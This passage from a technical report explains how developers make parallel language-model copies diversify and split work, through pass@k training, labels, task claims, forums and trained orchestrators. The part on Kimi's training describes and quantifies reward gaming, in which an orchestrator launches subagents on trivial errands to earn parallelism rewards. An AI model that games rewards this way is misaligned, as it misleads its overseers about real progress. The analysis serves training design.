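| 50% | 99.6% | 0.06 |
| 90% | nearly 100% | 0.0000008 |

Problems that the model solves less than about a quarter of the time gain weight, and the others lose it. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) argues that ordinary training wastes much of its effort raising the success rate on problems that the model would already solve in a handful of attempts. But the extra weight doesn't help with problems that the model never solves. Even at a 1% success rate, all eight attempts fail together 92% of the time, and the algorithm can't learn anything from a group of identical failures.

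The factor $(1-p)^{k-1}$ is the chance that the other $k-1$ attempts all fail. It appears because an attempt raises the group's best score only if no other attempt is as good. If three attempts score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, their marginal contributions are 0.3, 0 and 0. If the second attempt had also scored 0.9, all three contributions would be zero.

#### When the best strategy is to vary

Pass@k rewards variety only when the model is unsure which answer is right. If the model can tell, the reward is highest when every attempt gives the right answer. Suppose that 70% of faults with the same symptoms have cause A and 30% have cause B, and that each attempt names one cause. A model trained on single attempts learns to always name A and is right 70% of the time. With two attempts, the best shared rule is to name A with probability 0.7, and at least one attempt is then right 79% of the time.

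The weighting also doesn't distinguish a new approach from a lucky repetition of an old one. If eight attempts use the same familiar method and only one succeeds, that one gets the full reward. A novelty bonus would favor a successful attempt that used a different method.

### What pass@k training achieves

Ordinary training mostly improves single attempts. In tests on Qwen3-1.7B, *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found that GRPO raised accuracy on one attempt from 19% to 43% across five benchmarks, but accuracy on the best of 32 attempts rose only from 63% to 69%.

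Chen, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models*, trained on the set-level reward directly. The basic version divided the attempts at a problem into groups of $k$ and gave every attempt its group's best reward. This was wasteful because each attempt belonged to only one group. Putting each attempt into many random groups gave similar results with a quarter of the theoretical computation. They then derived a formula that averages over all possible groups, which removes the remaining randomness from the grouping.

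With eight attempts and groups of four, the formula gives a lone correct attempt a training signal of 1.00. If four attempts are correct, each gets only 0.12. If five are correct, every group of four contains a correct attempt, so training on that problem stops. GRPO would give signals of 2.65, 1.00 and 0.77 in the same three cases. The new formula still makes correct attempts more likely and wrong ones less likely, but its signal fades much sooner as more attempts succeed.

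Chen, Qin and colleagues report that pass@k kept improving under this training, without lowering accuracy on single attempts, while it barely moved under ordinary training. Ordinary training afterward turned some of the wider exploration into better single attempts. A seven-billion-parameter model trained in this sequence outperformed GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on a set of logic puzzles.

Later papers disagree about whether to train a model for the same number of attempts, $k$, that it will make in use. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) trained on 12,000 mathematics problems with $k$ set to 1, 4 or 8, and got the best score for a given number of attempts by training with the nearest $k$. But *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that its own objective, which in effect combines many values of $k$, could beat training on one $k$ even at that $k$. So training for exactly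 16 attempts may not be best for a developer who plans to run 16 copies.

The other disagreement is about how pass@k training affects single attempts. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (2026) proves that a pass@k update can make them less accurate. The model uses the same weights for every problem, so an update that helps with a hard problem can hurt on an easy one. Ordinary training would balance the two, but pass@k emphasizes the hard problem far more. This doesn't contradict Chen, Qin and colleagues' results, because the conflict arises only if the problems require opposing changes to the weights. A developer can check for it by tracking single-attempt accuracy during training.

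### Writing several answers in one context

Separate attempts draw from the same probabilities, no matter how good the reward is. In the fault example, this means two attempts include the cause at most 79% of the time. A single session that writes both answers can do better because it can read the first before writing the second. If it writes A first, it can always write B second, so that the pair always includes the cause.

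Separate copies can't know that another has just written A, so they are limited by Yuan and colleagues' bound on how often copies all give different answers. The bound doesn't limit a single session that writes a list, because the session can see what it has already written.

Puri and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to reason once and then list three answers. The reward was the number of correct answers in the list, and a further rule discouraged repeats. They compared these lists with three separate answers from a model trained to give one answer. The tasks were giving possible diagnoses (DDXPlus), answering trivia questions with some of the evidence removed (HotPotQA), and solving short programming problems (MBPP).

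| Task | Tokens, separate answers | Tokens, one list | Accuracy of one answer, separate | Accuracy of first answer, list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDXPlus | 1,191 | 677 | 50% | 42% |
| HotPotQA | 1,466 | 544 | 19% | 19% |
| MBPP | 512 | 235 | 29% | 49% |

The lists took less compute to generate because the model did not repeat its reasoning for each answer. On MBPP, a list contained 1.35 correct programs on average, compared with 0.98 among three separate attempts. The single-answer model averaged 0.95 when asked for a list without retraining, so the list training contributed to the gain. In the diagnosis task, 30 answers from the list-trained model included about eight different diagnoses, compared with four from the single-answer model. The MBPP figures for variety are less reliable because the syntax-tree test counts rearranged code as new.

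#### Giving each answer something to specialize in

Seeing earlier answers lets a model avoid repeating them, but it still needs a reason to do so. Bahlous-Boldi, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Vector Policy Optimization*, provide one for tasks whose score has several parts, such as the separate tests that a program must pass. Their method, VPO, also has the model list three answers. It then draws random weights for the parts of the score, finds the best answer in the list under those weights, and repeats this for many draws. The reward for the list $S$ is the average,

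$$R(S) = \mathbb{E}_{w}\Bigl[\max_{y\in S}\, w\cdot r(y)\Bigr]$$

where $r(y)$ holds the separate scores of answer $y$ and $w$ holds the weights.

Suppose three programs are run on two groups of tests. One passes every test in the first group and none in the second, another does the reverse, and a third passes 60% of each. With equal weights, the third scores 0.6 and the other two 0.5, so ordinary training favors the third. Under VPO, a list with three copies of the third program also earns 0.6, but a list with all three programs earns 0.76, because one of the first two scores highest whenever either group gets more than 60% of the weight.

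Rewording a program doesn't change which tests it passes, so it earns nothing under this reward. Strange answers that fail every test also earn nothing. But VPO can't distinguish between two different approaches that get the same scores, even if one would be a better starting point for further work.

Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues compared VPO with several alternatives on four tasks. The table shows the best score among 30 answers, using the fixed weights that the ordinary training had optimized.

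| Training | MuSiQue (multi-step questions) | Maze | EUREQA (chains of clues) | ToolRL (tool use) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.423 | 0.714 | 0.153 | 0.123 |
| GRPO, one answer | 0.728 | 0.432 | 0.236 | 0.925 |
| Best-of-k, separate answers | 0.802 | 0.577 | 0.237 | 0.954 |
| List of three, fixed weights | 0.633 | 0.436 | 0.267 | 0.905 |
| VPO | 0.832 | 0.593 | 0.279 | 0.952 |

VPO beat GRPO on every task. It also beat list training with fixed weights, so listing alone doesn't explain its success. Its lead over best-of-k training was smaller, and it had no lead on tool use. With three answers instead of 30, best-of-k training did better than VPO on three of the four tasks. In the maze, when each model had 30 tries, the untrained model did better than every trained one, including the one trained with VPO.

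Each VPO attempt contains three answers, so VPO also gets three times as many scores to learn from. To check whether this explained the gain, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues gave GRPO three times as many attempts on MuSiQue. GRPO's best of three answers then scored 0.763, up from 0.741, but VPO still scored 0.779. On a test of competitive programming, GRPO did better when the model had one attempt, and VPO overtook it as the number of attempts grew. VPO also gave little benefit on a chat task where the same response was nearly always best on every part of the score, because there was almost nothing to specialize in.

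Writing all the answers in one context is slower than writing them in parallel, as Puri and colleagues acknowledge, because each answer has to wait for the one before it. For long investigations, one session can write only the list of approaches and separate copies can carry them out, but each copy then has to be told which approach to take.

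## Labels, task claims and shared records that tell copies apart

If two copies have the same weights and the same context, any reward changes their choices in the same way. In the two-hypothesis example, the best reward rule leads each copy to choose A with probability 2/3, which gives an average coverage of 7/6. To reach the full 1.5 every time, the copies need some difference to act on.

### Why identical copies can't settle on different roles

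Computer scientists encountered this problem decades ago in networks of identical processors that had to choose a leader. Dana Angluin proved in 1980 that no deterministic program can guarantee a single leader if the network is symmetric and the processors have no names. Aspnes's *Leader election* gives a short argument for processors that form a ring, run the same program and start in the same state. In the first round they all send the same messages, so they all receive the same messages and move to the same next state. The same happens in every later round, so if one processor ever declares itself leader, all the others do so at the same moment.

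The processors in this proof can exchange unlimited messages. Two deterministic copies with the same context would have the same problem. Each would offer to take task A, read the other's identical offer, and switch to task B, so both would still choose the same task.

Random draws can break the tie, but they can't guarantee to do so by a fixed deadline. If two copies toss coins and the one with heads takes A, they are still tied half the time after one toss and about one time in a thousand after ten. Itai and Rodeh's *Symmetry Breaking in Distributed Networks* gives a fast method for a ring of processors of any known size. In each phase, every remaining processor becomes a candidate with probability $1/a$, where $a$ is the number remaining. A lone candidate becomes the leader. If there are several candidates, only they go on to the next phase, and if there are none, all the remaining processors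 try again. The average number of phases approaches 2.44 as the ring grows, so even a thousand processors rarely need more than a handful.

This lottery works because the processors see each result and can draw again. The limit on independent draws described earlier still applies to copies that choose only once, without seeing one another's choices.

Emmons and colleagues prove a related result about teams that share both a reward and a rule. If training finds a rule that the copies can't improve by all making the same small change, then no single copy can improve the team's result by changing alone, however large its change. To see why, suppose one copy could help by switching to B. Let every copy choose B with a small extra probability $\varepsilon$. The chance that exactly one copy switches is proportional to $\varepsilon$, while the chance that two or more switch is proportional to $\varepsilon^2$,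 which is much smaller. The small shared change would therefore also help, contradicting the assumption.

In the example, coverage stays at 7/6 whatever one copy does, as long as the other keeps choosing A with probability 2/3. It rises only if both change, in opposite directions. If one copy raises its probability by $d$ and the other lowers its own by $d$, coverage becomes

$$\frac{7}{6} + 1.5\,d^2$$

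Changing several copies together, each in a different way, can improve a well-trained team even when retraining just one copy brings no gain. A developer who tried only the latter might wrongly conclude that the team couldn't do better. Emmons and colleagues show that, outside some special cases, a team can gain from small joint changes like these if and only if its shared rule makes some choices at random. In games with randomly generated rewards, the best shared rule they found did so in 36% to 60% of cases, depending on the size of the game.

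The program that starts the copies can easily label each one with a number, which gives identical copies a way to choose different work. If both copies rank the hypotheses by value and take the one whose rank matches their number, copy 1 takes A, copy 2 takes B, and coverage is 1.5. With ten copies and ten equally valuable items, the same rule raises average coverage from about 6.5 items to all ten.

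The rule requires the copies to rank the items in the same order. If copy 2 mistakenly ranked B first, it would take its second choice, A, and collide with copy 1. Copies of one model that have read the same text tend to produce the same ranking, so the similarity that causes herding also makes a numbered rule more reliable.

### Random seeds held for a whole run

A designer who doesn't know the items in advance can still give each copy a random difference that it keeps. *Coordinated Exploration in Concurrent Reinforcement Learning* (Dimakopoulou and Van Roy, 2018) studies this for simple learning agents that explore the same unknown environment and pool their data as they go. It argues that such agents must adapt to new data, stick to plans that take many steps, and explore different things.

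Two obvious methods each fail one of these requirements. In the first, every agent draws a new random guess about the environment that fits the data before each step, and acts as if it were true. The agents differ from one another, but each keeps changing its guess. In the second, every agent assumes the best case that the data allow. This involves no randomness, so agents with the same data do the same thing.

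In seed sampling, each agent draws its random numbers once, at the start. A fixed formula then combines this seed with the pooled data. For a single unknown quantity, such as the reward at the end of a path, agent $k$ acts as if the value were

$$\mu_t + \sigma_t z_k$$

where $\mu_t$ is the current estimate, $\sigma_t$ is the remaining uncertainty and $z_k$ is the agent's seed. An agent with a high seed for some path stays hopeful about it and keeps going. As data come in, the uncertainty shrinks and the agents' views converge.

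Dimakopoulou and Van Roy designed one test in which agents had to commit to a direction. Agents started in the middle of a chain of 100 points and had 150 steps. One end held a large reward and the other an equally large penalty. The agents that redrew their guesses wandered back and forth without reaching either end, and adding more of them didn't help. About half the agents with seeds headed each way. When the first one reached an end, the others learned which direction was right, and any still heading the wrong way could turn around.

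Another test required the agents to spread out. Each agent had to commit to one of ten paths with unknown rewards, some slightly more uncertain than others. The agents that assumed the best case all went to the most uncertain path first, then to the next. It took 100,000 of them to match the average result of 100 agents with seeds. On a harder problem, finding the most rewarding ten-step route through a random network, the total shortfall from the best possible reward was 49.9% higher for the best-case agents than for the agents with seeds, and 191% higher for the agents that redrew. In a follow-up, *Scalable Coordinated Exploration in Concurrent Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the agents learned to balance a pole on a cart. With seeds, the results improved quickly as agents were added, but adding agents had little or no effect with the other methods.

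None of these agents were language models, and each could calculate the best plan for its current guess. Sampling a language model at a high temperature is somewhat like redrawing a guess at every step, although the model also reads what it has already written, which helps it stick to a plan. The closest equivalent of a held seed is a line that stays in the prompt for the whole run, such as a starting hypothesis or a part of the code to suspect first.

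A seed lets a copy keep the same random choice over time, which matters on long tasks. But seeds don't guarantee that copies divide the work, because copies that draw seeds independently can draw the same one. If the designer instead gives each copy a different seed, the seeds become labels.

### What copies do with a label

A label helps only if the copies connect it to the work. DivvyBench, which Yuan and colleagues published in September 2026, tests whether they do. Two copies of an open model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, have ten steps to take eight targets, such as colored balls on a table. They choose targets at the same time in each step and can't exchange messages, but they see what happened in earlier steps.

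In the splitting version, a copy gets a target only if the other copy doesn't choose it too. If both choose it, the target stays where it was. In the joining version, the copies get a target only if both choose it. The mixed version has four targets of each kind. An episode succeeds only if the copies take all eight targets. In the splitting version, a pair needs at least four steps and one copy working alone would need eight, so a pair that runs out of time has done worse than a single copy.

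The two prompts differed in one line, which named one copy the Leader and the other the Follower. At temperature 0, this label alone didn't help. The copies failed every episode of the splitting version with colored balls, with or without it. The label didn't specify which copy should take the red ball, so both chose the most obvious ball, collided, and then changed their choices in the same way. A higher temperature led them to choose differently on some steps, but it also did so in the joining version, where they had to agree.

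#### Why predicting the other copy fails

If a copy expects its partner to take the red ball, it can take the blue one. Psychologists call such reasoning about others "theory of mind", and several published methods prompt language models to do it. Yuan and colleagues tested a basic version in which each copy compares its past predictions with what its partner did, predicts the partner's next choice, and acts on the prediction.

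The partner is making the same prediction, so if both copies expect red, both switch to blue and both predictions are wrong. In the splitting version, copies predicted their partner's choice correctly only 34% of the time on the first step. Accuracy was about 31% on later steps, so seeing the partner's past choices didn't help. In the joining version, accuracy was above 90%, but the copies did even better without making predictions.

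Prediction also becomes unwieldy in large teams. In a separate test with 100 agents that shared a stock of fish or another renewable resource, the predictions were often so long that a copy ran out of space or produced an answer the software couldn't read. The basic method lost 37% of its decisions this way.

#### Deriving the split from the label and the scene

Yuan and colleagues' method, Theory of Scene, is also just a prompt. It asks each copy whether the work is already divided between the copies or still open to both. Then it asks whether each target requires every copy at once, exactly one copy, or several stages in order. When targets need every copy, all copies take the first such target in a common order. When targets need exactly one copy, the copies divide the list according to their labels. The table shows the share of episodes in which the copies took all eight targets, at temperature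 0.7.

| What the prompt asks each copy to do | Splitting | Joining | Mixed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the most useful action | 40.7% | 96.7% | 56.7% | 64.7% |
| Predict the partner and respond | 72.7% | 86.7% | 54.0% | 71.1% |
| Derive the split from label and scene | 99.3% | 100.0% | 99.3% | 99.6% |

The result was similar with three other models, which completed 98% to 100% of episodes on average, and with teams of up to five copies.

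The method still depends on the copies having different labels. When Yuan and colleagues kept the reasoning instructions but gave both copies the same description, success in the splitting version collapsed.

| Label | Temperature 0 | Temperature 0.7 | Temperature 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7% | 12.7% | 11.3% |
| "A0" and "A1" | 92.7% | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| "Leader" and "Follower" | 100.0% | 99.3% | 99.3% |

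Angluin's proof for identical deterministic processors predicts the failure at temperature 0. A higher temperature made up for a weak label but not for a missing one.

The rise from 71.1% to 99.6% overstates how much the copies worked out on their own, because the winning prompt contains the rule for dividing a list. When Yuan and colleagues added the instructions about targets to the prediction prompt, its success rate in the splitting version rose from 72.7% to 91.3%, closing about 70% of the gap to the best result. In the joining version, its success rate fell from 86.7% to 68.7% because the copies still acted on their predictions, which could differ. A designer who knows that every item needs exactly one copy can skip most of this reasoning and tell each copy which positions on the list to take. The longer prompt is more useful when the copies have to work out which items to divide and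 which to work on together.

For pure splitting, showing one copy the list of targets in reverse order was even simpler and worked nearly as well. With the plain prompt, success in the splitting version rose from 40.7% to 94.7%, because each copy started from the top of its own list. In the joining version, the same change cut the plain prompt's success from 96.7% to zero. The copies that derived the split succeeded 93.3% of the time in the joining version. They often sorted the targets by name, which gave both copies the same order again.

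Copies that follow a common rule also make the same mistakes together. In the five-agent version of the shared-resource test, the stock doubled after each round up to a fixed limit, so the group could safely take half of a full stock. The copies using Theory of Scene usually divided that half among themselves, but sometimes they divided the whole stock in a single round, which destroyed it and ended the run. In one of the three scenarios, half the groups had done this by round 12. The resource still lasted for 85.2% of the 12 rounds on average, compared with 32.2% with the prediction prompt.

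### Finding a rule during the task

*LoopBench* (Parsaee, Talebirad and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can find a way out of such a deadlock without being told the rule. It put 3, 5 or 11 copies in a ring and asked each to choose one of two colors that differed from both neighbors' colors. In a ring with an odd number of copies, at least one pair of neighbors always has the same color, so the goal was to leave only one such pair. If all the copies start with the same color and each switches to avoid its neighbors, they all switch together forever. Each copy could see its neighbors' past colors and write private notes for its next turn.

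OpenAI's reasoning model o3 usually escaped this loop, while GPT-4.1 Nano almost never did. The table shows how close the copies stayed to the best possible arrangement over 15 steps. A score of 100% means they kept to that arrangement throughout, and 0% means they did not improve on their starting arrangement.

| Method | 3 copies | 5 copies | 11 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 72.5% | 57.5% | 69.9% |
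| GPT-4.1 Nano | 1.2% | 4.4% | 2.5% |
| Simple program that updates its color 30% of the time | 75.0% | 80.0% | 83.2% |

The simple program did better than o3 on all three rings. Because it pauses at random, neighbors seldom switch at the same moment. The o3 copies came up with something similar and began writing notes with advice such as waiting a turn to see whether the neighbors would resolve the clash. But waiting can't help if every copy waits and then switches together. In the run that Parsaee and colleagues illustrate, three of five copies held their colors while the other two kept switching, so the copies still relied partly on chance differences between them. Once o3 had reached a good arrangement, it was better than the simple program at keeping it.

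In a small additional test on the three-copy ring, GPT-5.1 found a more direct solution. When all the copies kept clashing, the one with the smallest ID number switched and the others stayed. All the models could have used this label, because every copy's prompt included its number from the start. This matches DivvyBench's finding that a label alone isn't enough, and it suggests that more capable models may be better at noticing what a label is for.

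A weaker model can also use the rule if it is given a stronger model's notes. The smaller model o3-mini consistently failed on the three-copy ring, but it succeeded in two of three trials when its prompt included o3's notes. LoopBench shows that models sometimes discover such rules, but it can't show how often, because it had only five runs per setting in the main experiment and even fewer in these extra tests. A designer has little reason to leave the discovery to chance, since one sentence in the prompt can state the rule.

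### Claiming tasks

Fixed labels work well when every copy can see the full list of tasks at the start. On a long project, where tasks appear and finish at unpredictable times, copies can claim tasks as they go. Carlini used this method with 16 copies that wrote a C compiler. Before starting a task, such as parsing "if" statements, a copy created a text file named after the task in a shared folder. The copies exchanged files through git, a system that tracks changes to shared code. If two copies tried to claim the same task, git accepted the first claim and the second copy had to pick another task. When a copy finished, it merged its work with everyone else's and deleted the file.

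The order in which claims arrive breaks the symmetry, so the copies don't need different labels or preferences. In the two-hypothesis example, both copies can try to claim A. One succeeds, and the other finds A taken and claims B, for a coverage of 1.5. Carlini's copies usually picked what he calls the "next most obvious" problem. With claims, this shared preference leads the team to work through the problems in order of obviousness instead of constantly colliding.

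Claims also work better than fixed labels when a copy fails to start. If copy 1 never starts, copy 2 can claim A for a coverage of 1, instead of the 0.5 it would get from B under a fixed split. But if a copy stops after claiming a task, its file stays in the folder and blocks the others from taking that task until something removes it.

#### When there is only one task to claim

Task claims can separate copies only if the work divides into parts that different copies can take. At first, each copy could take a different failing test. After the compiler passed 99% of the tests, each copy could try to compile a different open-source program, such as the database SQLite. Compiling the Linux kernel did not divide into parts this way, so all 16 copies got stuck on the same bug.

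Carlini solved this with GCC, a compiler that was known to work. He wrote a test program that compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with the copies' own compiler. If the kernel worked, the files compiled with the copies' compiler weren't causing the problem. If it failed, a copy could recompile some of those files with GCC to narrow down the cause. This let the copies fix different bugs in different files at the same time.

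Suppose ten files each trigger a separate bug, and each copy's test uses the new compiler on a random tenth of the files. Each copy then faces about one bug on average, and two copies share a bug only about 10% of the time. Before the change, all the copies faced the same first bug. This method finds only bugs that show up in a single file, so Carlini still had to search separately for pairs of files that worked alone but failed together.

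He also used random differences in testing. A full set of tests took hours, so each copy could run a random 1% or 10% of it instead. The samples differed between copies, so together the copies covered all the files. Because each copy kept the same sample, it could still tell when its own changes had broken something that used to work.

Task claims stop two copies from working on the same task at once, but the copies can still write the same code for different tasks. Carlini found that the copies often reimplemented existing functions, so he gave one copy the job of merging duplicate code. Others worked on documentation, speed or the overall design.

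The team produced a compiler of about 100,000 lines in two weeks without an orchestrator, for just under $20,000. The project had no comparison run without task claims, so we can't tell how much duplication the claims prevented.

### Sharing a forum

A claim records only that a task is taken. On a forum, copies can also describe what they have tried, ask for help and agree on who does what. Copies can still collide if they all start at once, because the forum is empty when they make their first choices. In the case where 18 of 30 copies chose the same branch name, all 30 had started at once. Two copies can also post the same plan at the same moment, and nothing rejects the second post.

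Anthropic compared two ways of using agents to search for software vulnerabilities, flaws that an attacker could exploit. In one, a team of 45 copies shared a forum and could look anywhere in 15 open-source projects. They reviewed one another's reports, and a separate agent decided whether each finding was valid and new. In the other, agents worked alone, each on a part of the code that the researchers had assigned.

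| Claude Mythos Preview | Team with a forum | Separate agents |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities found | 266 | 21 |
| Tokens used | 27 million | 6.5 million |
| Found per million tokens | 9.9 | 3.2 |

The team appears to have been three times as efficient as the separate agents, but the separate agents had been told to look in the core directories, and about half of the team's finds were outside them. Anthropic describes the two methods as comparable in tokens per vulnerability when only finds in those directories are counted. The forum may therefore have helped in this experiment mainly by letting the copies move to wherever vulnerabilities were easiest to find, though even that advantage may come from their freedom to search elsewhere rather than from the forum. To separate the two effects, Anthropic would have to give 45 copies the same freedom without a forum.

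Only 12 vulnerabilities appeared in both sets, and Anthropic calls the methods largely complementary. But those 12 are more than half of what the separate agents found. The team missed the other nine despite using four times as many tokens, so assigning some copies to particular places can still turn up vulnerabilities that a free-moving team overlooks.

Finding vulnerabilities is an easy task to share because missing one doesn't break another copy's work. Anthropic also had teams of 10 to 80 copies spend 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game, whose parts had to fit together. Each team had a forum and a shared code repository, and copies proposed changes to the code through pull requests.

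Anthropic measured how many of these proposals the teams merged, and how much each copy worked on files that other copies had also written. A team can do well on the first measure by avoiding shared files, so the two measures have to be read together.

| Model | Share of proposals merged | Work on shared files |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | Low, and falling sharply in larger teams | Some |
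| Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview | High | Very little |
| Sonnet 5 | High | Relatively high |

With 80 copies each, the Opus 4.6 team opened 980 proposals and the Sonnet 4.6 team opened 876, but both merged few. Many proposals conflicted with one another, and the copies abandoned them. The Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview teams mostly avoided these conflicts by having each copy keep to its own files. Only the Sonnet 5 team merged most of its work while sharing files.

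Telling the copies which kinds of teams to form, such as programmers, artists and play testers, made little difference. Putting one copy in charge as chief executive also made little difference. Every model built bad games, with confusing interfaces and a pace that no human could follow. Working in separate files prevented the copies from overwriting one another's work, but it didn't make the combined game good.

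## An orchestrator that hands out the subtasks

A designer can let one session assign work to all the copies, instead of having each copy choose its own through a shared forum or folder of claims. This session, the orchestrator, reads the request, splits it into subtasks and sends each subagent a brief, a prompt describing its part. In the two-hypothesis example, the orchestrator tells one copy to check A and the other to check B, which gives a coverage of 1.5. The differing briefs break the symmetry between the copies, so they need no other label.

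When an orchestrator hands out the subtasks, the designer has to reward it for splitting the work well, and only that one session has to learn how. A reward rule for collisions can't affect a subagent that works only on what it was given, because it doesn't choose its item. The orchestrator can also see its first brief while it writes the second, much like the single sessions that produced the most varied lists for Cui and colleagues. But if the orchestrator overlooks a hypothesis, no subagent will check it.

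Anthropic found that its agents work together efficiently when they can treat one another as tools with well-defined inputs and outputs, and less well when they are long-lived peers with no clear hierarchy. An orchestrator and its subagents treat one another as tools.

### From the request to the merged answer

Agents can duplicate work at every stage of Claude Research, a system Anthropic described in June 2025. Its orchestrator, called the lead agent, analyzes the user's request, makes a plan and launches several subagents that search in parallel, as The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent using multiple AI agents* explains. The lead agent waits for all of them to finish, reads their reports, and then either launches more subagents or writes the answer.

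| Stage | How duplication can enter |
|---|---|
| The lead splits the request | Two subtasks cover the same ground under different names |
| The lead writes the briefs | A vague brief lets each subagent pick its own angle, and copies tend to pick the same one |
| The subagents search | Two subtasks need the same background, so both subagents look it up |
| The lead starts another round | The lead has read only short reports, so it may send a subagent to pages that another has already read |
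| The lead merges the reports | Two subagents report a fact from the same page, and the lead mistakes this for independent confirmation |

Vague instructions led subagents to duplicate work in early versions of Claude Research. The lead agent would give a subagent a short instruction, such as to research the semiconductor shortage. ByteByteGo's *How Anthropic Built a Multi-Agent Research System* describes a case in which one subagent looked into the 2021 chip shortage while two others ran nearly identical searches on supply chains in 2025.

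To remedy this, Anthropic taught the lead to write fuller briefs. According to ZenML, each brief needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries for the task. Without these details, subagents repeated one another's work, left gaps or failed to find what they needed. The boundaries do the most to prevent duplication, because a subagent can't see its teammates' briefs. In a brief on the 2021 shortage, the lead could tell the subagent to stop at the end of 2022 because another subagent is covering later years.

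Some requests are easy to divide. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* gives the example of finding the board members of all the information technology companies in the S&P 500, a list of large American companies. The lead can assign each subagent different companies, and no company has to appear in two briefs. A request about "the semiconductor shortage" comes with no such list, so the lead has to invent the categories and check that they don't overlap.

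The evidence for fuller briefs is what engineers saw when they watched the system work, rather than a count of duplicated searches before and after the change. But it fits the label experiments, where copies divided targets reliably only when something in the prompt connected each copy to particular targets.

Waiting for every subagent is slow when one takes much longer than the rest. The Decoder reports that Anthropic wanted to move to asynchronous execution, in which agents can start new subagents without waiting for the others. Suppose two subagents take 10 and 2 steps in the first round, and 2 and 10 in the second. The two rounds take 20 steps if the lead waits for both subagents between rounds, but 12 if each subagent starts its second task as soon as it finishes its first. But then the lead must write some new briefs before reading all the old reports, so it may assign work that an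 unfinished subagent is about to complete.

### Training the orchestrator

Much of Claude Research's coordination came from its prompt. Epoch AI noted in August 2025 that the prompt specified the subagents' roles and how many to launch, and expected developers to replace such instructions with training. In February 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI published a method for doing this, called Parallel-Agent Reinforcement Learning, in *Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026).

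The method trains only the orchestrator. The subagents are earlier versions of the model with frozen weights. Training treats a subagent's report as an observation, like a web page the orchestrator has opened. It adjusts the probability of what the orchestrator wrote, including its decisions to launch subagents and the tasks it gave them, but not of anything the subagents wrote.

The Kimi Team gives two reasons for freezing the subagents. First, credit is hard to assign, because the correctness of the final answer doesn't show which subagents did well. Second, training the orchestrator and subagents together is unstable, because a brief that worked earlier might fail once the subagents change. To save computing power, the team began with small subagents and switched to larger ones later.

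Freezing the subagents removes the problem of dividing credit among them, but it doesn't separate the orchestrator's good briefs from its bad ones. If the orchestrator writes two good briefs and one useless one, and the final answer is correct, training makes all three more likely unless the designer estimates each subagent's contribution separately. Frozen subagents also can't learn to cooperate better, for example by reporting which pages they read. Xu and colleagues' WideSeek-R1 avoids this limit by training the lead agent and its subagents together.

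The training tasks favored parallel work but did not include instructions to work in parallel. Some required searching many independent sources or following several lines of reasoning that came together only at the end. Others involved analyzing long documents or downloading many files. These tasks would be hard to finish in a single session within the limits on steps and tool calls.

#### Three terms in the reward

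The orchestrator's reward for an answer $y$ to a task $x$ is

$$r(x,y) = \lambda_1\, r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2\, r_{\text{finish}} + r_{\text{perf}}(x,y)$$

The first term rewards launching subagents, the second rewards the share of subtasks that the subagents finish, and the third rewards the quality of the final result. The developers gradually reduce $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ to zero during training, so that by the end the reward depends only on the quality of the final result.

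The first term is meant to prevent what the Kimi Team calls serial collapse, in which the orchestrator does everything itself even though it could launch subagents. An untrained orchestrator writes poor briefs, so its first attempts at splitting the work may do worse than working alone. If it were trained on the result alone, it would then split the work less often and have few chances to get better at it.

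But an orchestrator can collect a reward for launching subagents by launching many of them without meaningfully dividing the task. The Kimi Team calls this spurious parallelism. The second term is meant to counter it by rewarding only subtasks that get finished.

The table illustrates both problems with invented numbers. The orchestrator succeeds 50% of the time working alone, 40% when it splits the task clumsily, and 70% once it has practiced splitting. Each of the two extra terms is worth up to 0.2 at the start, and subagents with real subtasks finish 90% of them.

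| What the orchestrator does | Result | Reward early in training | Reward at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works alone | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| Splits the task clumsily | 0.4 | 0.78 | 0.4 |
| Launches subagents that finish nothing, and works alone | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.5 |
| Launches subagents on trivial errands, and works alone | 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.5 |
| Splits the task well | 0.7 | 1.08 | 0.7 |

Without the extra terms, the clumsy split would earn less than working alone, and training would drift toward serial collapse. With only the launch term, the clumsy split would earn 0.60, less than the 0.70 for launching subagents that finish nothing. The finish term reverses that order, but trivial errands still earn more than the clumsy split, both early in training and at the end. Phasing out the extra terms only removes the advantage of trivial errands over working alone.

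The timing of the phase-out matters. If the terms disappear before the orchestrator has learned to split work well, working alone becomes the better choice again. If they stay too long, the orchestrator may learn to launch subagents whether or not they help. In Moonshot's training, accuracy and the amount of parallel work both rose gradually, which suggests that the orchestrator avoided serial collapse but doesn't show how much of the parallel work was useful.

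Neither extra term discourages duplication, because three subagents that all finish the same subtask earn as much from both terms as three that finish different ones.

### Counting critical steps

Moonshot also limits how long a run may take. It counts critical steps, a measure based on the critical path of a project, which is the longest chain of work that has to happen in sequence. A run consists of stages, and in each stage the orchestrator either uses a tool itself or launches a group of subagents. The total is

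$$\text{CriticalSteps} = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\Bigl(S_{\text{main}}^{(t)} + \max_i S_{\text{sub},i}^{(t)}\Bigr)$$

where $S_{\text{main}}^{(t)}$ is the number of steps the orchestrator takes in stage $t$, usually one, and $S_{\text{sub},i}^{(t)}$ is the number that subagent $i$ takes. Only the slowest subagent in each stage counts.

Suppose a task needs thirty different steps that can happen in any order. The orchestrator uses one step to launch three subagents.

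| Plan | Critical steps | Steps in all | Different steps done |
|---|---|---|---|
| The orchestrator works alone | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Subagents take 10, 10 and 10 | 11 | 31 | 30 |
| Subagents take 28, 1 and 1 | 29 | 31 | 30 |
| All three subagents take the same 10 | 11 | 31 | 10 |

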